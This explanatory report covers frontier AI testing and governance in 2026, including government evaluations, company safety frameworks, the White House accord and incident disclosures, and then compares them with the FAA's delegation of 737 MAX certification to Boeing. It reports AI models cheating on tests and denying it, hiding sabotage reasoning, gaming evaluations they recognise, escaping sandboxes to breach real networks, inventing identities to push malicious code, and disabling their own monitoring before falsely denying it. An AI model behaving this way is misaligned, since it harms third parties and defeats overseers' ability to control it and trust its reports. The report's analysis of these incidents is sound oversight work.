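UK AISI's best-documented evaluation concerns hacking. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test AISI gave to an Anthropic model announced in April 2026. The first is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

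Such exercises test one skill at a time, while a real attack on a company takes dozens of steps across many machines. So the institute built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". An attacker must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of the network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write.

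Mythos Preview took over the network in three of its ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But an attacker needs to succeed only once. If the rate is 30% and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one takeover in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

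The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one because it had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has got into the network. The model also failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers before reaching that equipment, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it could attack the equipment itself. The institute expects that a larger token budget would have raised the scores. Even so, the test gave defenders a comparison of several developers' models on a network that none of those developers had built, which a company's claims about its own product could not provide.

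Scores like these can overstate a model's ability if it cheats. A model that finds the answer file instead of breaking into the system, for example, gets a score for a skill it may not have. In July 2026 the institute tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026) in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

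The institute has also tested for sabotage, in which a model secretly spoils the work it has agreed to do. It gave models tasks whose earlier steps already contained reasoning about sabotage, and checked whether they continued the sabotage. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview did continue, it reasoned privately about sabotage while presenting the work as harmless. The rate was 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and another Anthropic model, Sonnet 4.6. AISI doesn't know what causes the difference. Someone who read only the finished work would have missed the mismatch between reasoning and conduct, which is a good argument for giving testers the model's written reasoning as well as its answers.

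### How CAISSI borrowed a chemistry test

CAISSI has far fewer staff than its British counterpart, so it gets outside organisations to build some of its tests. DualChem, its first benchmark with the AI evaluation company Scale AI, came out in October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry as the subject and contributed its knowledge of the risks, while Scale provided people and experience in writing tests.

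DualChem is a benchmark of 600 questions on subjects such as designing and making molecules. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctorates checked them. The questions are ambiguous because the same process could produce a useful material or a dangerous one, whereas older benchmarks asked openly for something harmful. DualChem is meant to measure how much a model would help a novice and whether the model can tell which questions are risky.

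Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. They were typically right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%. Their ratings of how risky a question was often differed from the experts' ratings. The models usually answered a question even when they had identified that it could serve a harmful purpose. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but they did not find that pattern.

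This result is useful but not quite alarming. Answering an ambiguous chemistry question is often right, since most people who ask are students or working chemists. A model that can't tell harmless requests from dangerous ones would be worrying. A set of questions and answers also doesn't show whether a novice could carry out the work in a laboratory.

Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them, and says it could build similar tests in any field the government wants. But the arrangement is slow. The partners announced it in February 2025, and the first benchmark took 20 months to appear. Scale also sells testing services to private companies, so CAISSI needs enough chemists of its own to judge whether the test is good.

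### Models that suspect a test

All the models in UK AISI's sabotage evaluation could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when prompted to. Later models raise the suspicion without prompting. Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, the institute found that in 96% of runs the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, gives this figure from the research behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

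A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it, just as an employee may wonder whether a strange email is a security drill and still handle it properly. Anthropic has tried to measure the effect on conduct with tools that read the model's internal states. In 43% of its audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

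When a model suspects it is being tested, the damage to tests of skill is limited. A model that takes over a simulated network is able to do so, whether or not it believes the network is real. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model might have held back. The problem is worse for tests of conduct. If Mythos 5.2 behaves well in 100 runs but suspects a test in 96 of them, the tester has learned mostly how it behaves when it suspects it is being tested.

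Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise testers not to excuse a model's bad conduct on the grounds that it thought it was in a simulation. Their paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an earlier model that had attacked real people during one of the institute's tests. In replays, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

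Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 80% of simulated runs with Mythos 5 but only about 30% with Mythos 5.1. UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). More testing of the same kind can't settle this disagreement. A tester with full access could try to suppress that recognition inside the model and see whether it behaves worse, but one who can only send prompts has to build a more convincing test and hope the model doesn't recognise it.

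Companies face the same difficulty in their own tests, but they also have records of how customers use the model, which government testers mostly lack. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that tests before release remain necessary but can't be the main means of control, and that more weight should go to gradual release, live monitoring and incident handling. If that is right, a government that relies on a few weeks of testing before release is concentrating on a source of evidence that is getting weaker.

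### What public testers miss

Some dangers arise before there is a release to review. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into another company's network, according to the senators' letter. The executive order's 30-day window would not have helped, because it opens only when a company plans to release a model to partners. UK AISI acknowledged in October, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

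Officials can see models before launch if the company lets them. In September 2025, Anthropic said that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, along with unreleased configurations and internal security information. Ticong notes that a later review can still uncover problems, but too late for the company to change its safeguards before launch.

Testers also depend on the company's engineers to supply the unreleased model, switch off its safeguards for the test and explain how the filters work. A company that wanted to make a five-day test less effective could reply slowly rather than refuse the test.

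Public testers can also cause harm. In the test that Järviniemi and colleagues investigated, UK AISI gave AI agents internet access, as a real attacker would have, and had the developers' hacking safeguards disabled. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

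According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October, after tightening internet access and beginning to monitor tests as they ran. Anthropic and OpenAI released several new models during the pause, and the institute could not have run its most dangerous tests on them even with early access.

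### What companies did with the findings

The clearest case of government testers' findings changing a safeguard comes from Anthropic. The company gave government researchers early versions of its safeguards and data about its classifiers. The researchers tried to get round the safeguards and found weaknesses that informed changes to the company's defences. This probably worked because it happened before launch and with the company's help.

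Safeguards have also become harder to break over time. UK AISI's testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The institute works with companies on these protections and may deserve some of the credit, but the companies had their own reasons to improve them. The safeguards on every system the institute tested could still be bypassed in some way.

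The runaway hacking test also led to changes, mainly in how people run tests. Anthropic paused some external hacking evaluations and tightened containment and monitoring. A few weeks later, it kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute before launch. That decision has no public explanation, so there is no good basis for calling it a reaction to the findings.

Other results had no visible effect on a release. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2 in November although the model suspected it was being tested in nearly every run, and UK AISI published its warning about monitoring three weeks later. The institute could not have delayed the launch, and it says it does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

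The public record is thinner for CAISSI, partly because it had stopped publishing its reports by August. The senators asked the administration what legal authority it had for requesting any changes to a model, including informal requests made under the threat of export controls. They say the 18 days of negotiation in June took place "outside of public view". By their account, neither officials nor Anthropic has publicly described any changes to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 that officials may have secured in those talks.

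## Testing and risk mitigation by the AI firms themselves

Government testers have to ask for a model and then work with whatever the company gives them. The company's own staff can start testing on the first day of training. They know what data went into the model, they can run it with the safeguards off, and they can ask the engineer who built a filter how it works.

### What only the company can do

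The best argument for firm-led testing is that firms can act in time. Only OpenAI could have prevented its breach of July 2026, by containing the test better or switching the models off before they escaped. Most dangers that arise during training are also ones that only the developer can prevent.

Companies can also monitor their models on a scale that no public testing body could afford. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the July breach, with a computing overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The fully equipped American centre that the Institute for Progress proposes would have about $5.7 million a year for all its computing. A fifth of a frontier company's spending on running its best models is almost certainly many times that amount.

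The company also has to fix the problems that testing finds. A government tester who finds a way around a filter can describe it, but an engineer at the company has to retrain the filter and then check that it hasn't started blocking legitimate questions from biology students.

Firm-led testing also sensibly places the cost on the companies that build the models. Economists usually want whoever creates a risk to pay for reducing it, because they will then consider the expense when deciding whether to create the risk. If a government tested every model for free, it would give the most help to the company with the most careless engineers.

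President Trump made a cruder version of this argument in September 2026, when, according to Duball, he told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. That overstates the difficulty, since British government testers have found ways around the safeguards of every system they tried. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) quotes a more careful supporter, the engineering professor Shri Narayanan, who points out that companies need room to innovate in safety as well as in capability.

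OpenAI acknowledges in *a blueprint for a federal framework* that the US government has capabilities "no private company can replicate", including classified intelligence, expertise in defence against weapons of mass destruction, and secure computing. The case for firm-led work is therefore strongest for problems that need no secret knowledge, such as a leaky test environment or a weak filter, and much weaker for judging whether a model's chemistry advice would help a weapons programme.

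### Who pays for a missed danger

A company loses sales each week it spends testing a finished model. If it misses a danger, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product, such as the patients of a hospital whose computers stop working.

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the decision. A company could test a finished model for another month, which would cost $5 million for the testing and $100 million in profit lost to the delay. There is a 2% chance that the model has a flaw that will let criminals do $20 billion of damage. The extra month would catch such a flaw half the time, cutting the chance of damage to 1%.

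expected damage avoided = 0.01 × $20 billion = $200 million

An extra month of testing is worth $200 million in avoided damage and costs $105 million, so the company should do it. But the company would pay for only part of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers. If its share is a tenth, the month is worth $20 million to the company, less than the $105 million cost, so it releases the model now.

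In general, the company gains from testing only if

s × Δp × L > C

where s is the share of the damage that the company would bear, Δp is the fall in the probability of damage, L is the size of the damage and C is the cost of testing, including the delay. Here s would have to exceed 105/200, or 52.5%. Nobody in the example has to be reckless or dishonest.

Competition makes the decision harder. Suppose $70 million of the lost profit comes from customers going to rivals that didn't wait. If every company had to test for the extra month, that loss would disappear and the cost would fall to $35 million.

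| Share of the damage the company bears (invented) | What the extra month is worth to it | If it waits alone, at a cost of $105 million | If its rivals wait too, at a cost of $35 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 million | Releases now | Releases now |
| 20% | $40 million | Releases now | Tests |
| 60% | $120 million | Tests | Tests |

With these numbers, the company's decision doesn't change if its liability doubles to 20%, or if there is a common waiting period and liability stays at 10%, but it does change if both measures are combined. OpenAI has made the part of this argument that concerns competition about itself. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it says that a company holding back alone can lose ground to its rivals, and it wants companies to agree on points at which all of them must show adequate safeguards before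 going further. The proposal doesn't specify where the first point would be or how a company would pass it.

A company might bear more than a tenth of the damage from some accidents. If everyone blamed it for a disaster, it could lose its customers, investors and best engineers, and its loss might approach the whole of the damage. But people have to know which company to blame, and that may be unclear if a criminal used three companies' models. A company also can't lose more than it has, so its incentive to prevent harm is weakest for the largest disasters, which worry governments most. A company worth $500 billion would bear at most a quarter of $2 trillion in damage.

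Individual testers can also have a conflict of interest. If a tester owns shares in the company, recommending a month's delay may go against her own financial interest as well as her manager's planned launch date.

### How a safety framework works

Companies try to deal with this conflict by setting rules for themselves well before a launch. They write a safety framework, a policy that names dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each and lists the safeguards a model must have once it reaches one. The company then tests each new model against the thresholds and decides whether the framework allows its release.

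OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, had its hardest case so far in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, reported preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the framework's Critical level for hacking. Given the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

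OpenAI then ran more evaluations and concluded on 1 September that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The framework therefore required stronger safeguards, both against users who might use Astra to attack someone's network and against misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI has since released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

The framework had some effect here. OpenAI gave its own product its most alarming label, when a company that cared only about the launch date could have called the evidence inconclusive. But OpenAI also set the threshold, chose the tests, interpreted the results and decided that the safeguards were good enough. It was also rewriting the framework in August, while Astra was approaching the threshold. It had a good reason to do so, since the July breach had exposed problems that the old rules had not prevented.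 Even so, rules constrain a company only weakly if it can revise them as a model comes up against them.

Competition can also lead companies to loosen their own rules. OpenAI's April 2025 version of the framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached conditions, including that it publicly acknowledge the change. With this clause, OpenAI openly recognized the problem in the table above, that a company may find it too expensive to be the only careful one.

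Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could help to make weapons that already exist, and the higher one if it could help to make new ones. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, from September 2026, Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

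That doubt applies to every framework of this kind. The safeguards take effect only after a test has shown the capability, so a test that misses it leaves a dangerous model under the rules for a safe one. OpenAI's and Anthropic's levels are also hard to compare. OpenAI defines its Critical level for hacking by how much a model can do unaided, while Anthropic's biological thresholds depend on how novel the weapon is. Customers and ministers who hear that a model is "below the threshold" therefore need to know which company's threshold is meant.

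### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of six companies signed a pledge at the White House. Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, while *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) uses the title under which Trump published it, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for that company. Because xAI is now part of SpaceX, later White House statements list SpaceX instead. Microsoft and Amazon, which also build models, did not sign.

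The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four steps:

1. The company builds internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. The controls cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, and they should stop models from breaking into other systems in unintended ways.
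2. An internal team checks that the controls and the monitoring work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

Banks organise their risk control in much the same way, and the plan is reasonable for a young industry. But it is mostly a plan for checking procedures, and its four steps don't specify a level of danger at which a company must hold a model back. A company could follow every step, with all its controls operating as intended, and still release a model that most outsiders would consider too dangerous.

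The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They accepted that turning the steps into law might make sense at some point, but the accord creates no legal duty and carries no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding". House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments.

Trump argued that enforcement could be left to the companies because "they're really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He added that their companies would be at stake if something went wrong. The argument has some merit, since competitors have the skill to recognise a bad test and a commercial motive to point it out, and an accident at one company could bring regulation on them all.

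But OpenAI's engineers can't see inside Google's training runs, and most of the failures that matter happen there. Rivals who all want to avoid regulation may prefer to keep quiet about one another's mistakes. At the same event, Huang described the developers as "moving together as one", which suggests cooperation more than mutual policing.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) regards the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, though one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Zuckerberg likewise told reporters that it was a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do.

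Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, objected to relying so heavily on companies to police themselves when their interests might differ from the public's. Jia pointed to the recent hacking incidents and expected the consequences of such failures to grow as models improve. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm, because the public bears the consequences of the companies' decisions.

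Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticizes the accord as vague because it requires independent assessments without defining independence or who is qualified to do them. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the complaint is correct. NPR adds that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had previously promised them, so a company could comply with parts of it without changing its practices.

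In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). On the day of the signing, Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development. That weakened the pact a little further, since companies probably police themselves better when they expect a law to follow if they fail.

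### What the signatories have done since

Trump had talked about a board of about ten people to oversee AI safety. In October, a task force called the Super Intelligence Force began work under four officials, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as chair.

*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman who said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test. In response, the task force took its first action, telling AI companies to report any rogue behaviour and correct it immediately. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", among other failings.

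On 15 October the task force adopted its charter, which gives it 120 days, until around 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability", according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Clayton and the national cyber director will run a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

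The accord itself had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies and the White House published a timetable.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to keep watch on the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how and when it will put technical safety controls in place |
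| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The order is a little odd, because the companies are to hire auditors a month before they need any minimum standards for the auditors to check. The board committee may meet on the day those standards are due, and the companies will only "aim" to hold that meeting, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

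Each company also writes its own minimum standards, so six companies could meet the January deadline with six different definitions of a safe test environment. In its first two months, the accord produced meetings and a schedule, but no deadline had arrived by early December, so there is no evidence yet on whether the signatories will comply.

### The incidents of 2026

The accord's line about models that break into other systems followed a series of such cases, which three of the six companies had disclosed by the day of the signing. Anthropic had reported four in which Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta had disclosed a testing incident in which a model reached beyond its test environment, and OpenAI several.

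In the best-known breach, in July, OpenAI's models entered the network of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The breach led to a lawsuit and to much of the debate that brought the executives to the White House. OpenAI responded by tightening the security of its research environments and expanding its monitoring of models' written reasoning, hoping to notice a plan to escape before a model carried it out.

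On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI employees had raised concerns about the security risks of the company's models months before the Hugging Face breach, and that the company had ignored them. Duball, who summarises the report, adds that company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks.

This is close to the invented example, except that the hurry affected the safety of the test as well as the quality of its results. It doesn't prove that slower testing would have prevented the breach. Staff in any large company raise many warnings, and the ones that come true seem wiser in hindsight. But because nobody wrote the emails for the public, they are better evidence of how OpenAI made the decision than anything it published about its procedures.

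In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

A delay of about three months is bad under either likely explanation. If OpenAI didn't notice the breach for most of that time, its monitoring failed, and better software would help. If it noticed and waited, its monitoring worked but it put its duty to the victim second, and only a reporting rule would help. The breach also happened in a country that had no part in the White House accord and had no testers inside OpenAI.

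Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* reports that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June. Four days later it described two more recent cases. Agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* reports the company's view that this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents were just too persistent in trying to finish the job. OpenAI admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

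The summer's incidents show how the companies' earlier voluntary controls performed. Nobody had signed the accord yet, so it would be unfair to count the incidents as violations, but much of the accord consists of the same kinds of control. The two cases from October are more worrying because the accord's first step depends on monitoring, and everyone higher up, from the internal team to the board committee, relies on what it records. If an agent turns monitoring off, all of them have less to check.

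### OpenAI's pauses and new rules

OpenAI also took steps in 2026 that cost it money. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. On 28 September it halted the release of a new model over safety concerns. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on television that pacing the company's progress sometimes meant "not training a model", according to NPR.

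A pause is better evidence of a company's commitment to safety than a promise. OpenAI says that this one hurt it competitively, and eleven days without frontier training is a real sacrifice while rivals keep working. This behaviour doesn't fit the simple version of the incentive argument, in which a company always releases as soon as it can. But the September pause followed an escape, just as the August changes followed the Hugging Face breach. By then OpenAI had learned that the risk was larger than it had thought and that the public was watching closely, which raised both Δp and s in the formula. Stopping is harder when only a company's own staff know of a problem, and The New York Times' account of the ignored warnings suggests that OpenAI did not do so earlier in the year.

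OpenAI then tried to make the emergency measures routine. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are complete, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power already use them.

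Under a threshold framework, a model counts as safe until a test shows a dangerous skill. A safety case instead puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to explain why a training run won't go wrong. A gap in the argument is a reason to wait. The developer has to make the case before training continues, which is early enough to prevent an escape like the one in July.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, and says it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. Engineers can calculate the load at which a wing breaks, but nobody can yet calculate what a model will do when it finds an open network connection. A developer that both writes and approves its own safety case also has a conflict of interest.

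OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages, each with its own protections. During research, the company contains the model in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment. Before and during staff use, the company tests whether the model behaves as intended and monitors it closely. When it releases the model to customers, OpenAI adds protections against large-scale misuse and misbehaviour. A model needs a review before it moves to the next stage.

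The first two stages of OpenAI's safety measures for models in development cover the period before public release, which release-centred policies leave out. OpenAI now runs frontier training without a live internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically, and a central system can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Earlier in November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads.

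An agent can send a great many commands in thirty-five seconds. That figure is also measured from when someone gives the order, so it excludes the time it takes to notice that something is wrong. In the Medicare case, three months passed before the victim knew.

### How far to trust a company's own disclosures

A company's embarrassing disclosures about itself are usually credible. OpenAI had no reason to invent a breach of a health insurance portal or a model that lied about switching off its monitors. Its reports have also been useful to other developers that run agents, who can check their own systems for the same faults.

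The reports are weaker evidence of candour when someone outside the company already knows about the failure. A company that has been hacked or a government that receives strange visa applications can go public on its own. Reporting a failure with no outside victim, such as when agents weakened OpenAI's monitoring, is better evidence because nobody would have heard of it if the company had kept quiet.

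Incident counts are close to useless for comparing companies. OpenAI's 19 cases might mean that its agents behave badly, that it runs more of them, or that it looks harder for incidents. A company with no monitoring would have nothing to report. If customers and journalists treat the longest list as the worst record, companies have a commercial incentive to look less carefully. This is a good reason for the government's planned reporting system to set the same requirements for every company.

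Outsiders can easily check some of a company's claims. An inspector could order a training job halted and time how long it takes to stop, or try to reach a website from inside the sandbox. A company's explanations of why a model behaved as it did are harder to check. To check OpenAI's suggestion that an agent was merely too persistent, an outsider would need the full transcript and probably the chance to rerun the model under different instructions.

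The hardest thing for a company to prove is that its list is complete. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and they solve it by catching fish twice. Suppose that an outside team with its own access to OpenAI's records searched the same period and found six incidents, four of which were already among the company's 19. The six and the four are invented. The outsiders' sample suggests that the company had caught two-thirds of the total, which gives

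estimated total = 19 × 6 / 4 ≈ 28

The two lists together contain 21 incidents, so about seven would remain that neither side had found. The true number would probably be higher, because the formula assumes that the searches are independent, and both would tend to catch the obvious cases. If the outside team used only the alerts from the company's own monitors, it would miss whatever the monitors missed, and the estimate would be too low.

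## What happened when the US aviation regulator delegated certification to Boeing

American aircraft makers also do much of their own checking, but on behalf of a regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA must certify every new airliner design before it can carry passengers. It lets the manufacturers' engineers do most of this work, but it makes the final decision and can take back any part of the work.

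This delegation looked like a success for a long time, until two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software that pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. The FAA had delegated approval of key safety documents for that software to Boeing.

The most detailed official account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and its tone is harsh, but it is based on Boeing's internal emails and the work of other investigators, including the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel the FAA commissioned to examine the certification.

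### Who the delegated engineers work for

The FAA and its predecessors have delegated some checks since the 1920s, and Congress has repeatedly expanded the practice since it created the agency in 1958, according to FAA testimony (2019). A manufacturer's engineers know the product better than any official, and the agency has never had enough staff to inspect everything.

Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers. Many were paid by a manufacturer, but each dealt regularly with an FAA official who supervised the work. In 2005 the agency created the Organization Designation Authorization, which gives the authority to a company and lets it choose the engineers. Boeing had about 1,500 of these "authorized representatives", who were supposed to act for the FAA while Boeing paid, supervised and promoted them.

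The new system also put Boeing managers and advisers between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, partly because the FAA wanted its specialists to spend less time answering queries. A former Boeing safety engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that engineers under the old one knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check was now missing. That is one person's memory, but a 2016 Boeing survey supports it. Of the representatives who replied, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

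In principle, the manufacturer shows that a design meets the rules and the FAA confirms that it does. The agency can delegate that confirmation for familiar, low-risk parts but is meant to keep it for new and safety-critical ones. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. Much of this work is routine, but delegating so much of it makes the choice of the remaining 6% very important.

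The FAA delegated more of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing as the work went on. It had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft.

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 employees, of whom 24 were engineers and only six were senior engineers. That is one engineer for every 62 Boeing representatives, and the engineers also had their own certification work. Still, Burleson (2019), testifying for the agency, told senators that FAA engineers and test pilots had spent 110,000 hours on the MAX over five years. At 1,800 hours a year each, that is about 12 people working full time, but they spent too little of that time on MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both MAX crashes.

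### How MCAS got through certification

Boeing was rushing to compete with a new, more fuel-efficient Airbus, so it put larger engines on its existing 737 rather than design a new aircraft. The engines had to sit further forward and higher, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

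In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance was based on pilots reacting within four seconds. Boeing regarded four seconds as typical and recorded the slower response in internal documents for years. Several authorized representatives knew of it but did not tell the FAA, because no rule required them to.

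The information the FAA did receive made MCAS sound minor. In 2013 Boeing employees worried that calling it a new function could bring "greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an older system called Speed Trim, and an authorized representative agreed. Boeing insists that it never hid MCAS and that its staff repeatedly told regulators about it by name, sometimes calling it new. The House committee accepts that Boeing disclosed the system's existence but criticizes how little emphasis Boeing gave it. Emphasis matters because an office with two technical staff per aircraft programme has to rely on the manufacturer to tell it what deserves attention. The FAA produced 88 "issue papers" on features of the MAX, and none was specifically about MCAS.

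The most dangerous change came late, on 30 March 2016, when Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS work at lower speeds and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Within hours, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about it.

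Boeing didn't update the certification plans to reflect the change. FAA test pilots learned of it by flying the new version, but they didn't tell the agency's other offices.

The agency then delegated to Boeing the approval of the two documents most likely to reveal the problem. In 2015 it had decided to retain approval of the stabilizer's safety analysis, but in December 2016 it accepted a new version and delegated the approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the safety analysis for the automatic flight controls because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. It certified the aircraft two months later.

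Boeing engineers had noticed the two most important flaws, but their concerns did not reach the FAA. In December 2015 an authorized representative asked whether a single failed sensor could mislead MCAS, which used only one of the aircraft's two such sensors at a time. In June 2016 a representative asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. A colleague doubted that this was a safety issue but conceded that a pilot could "fight the MCAS input" and end up with the stabilizer badly out of position.

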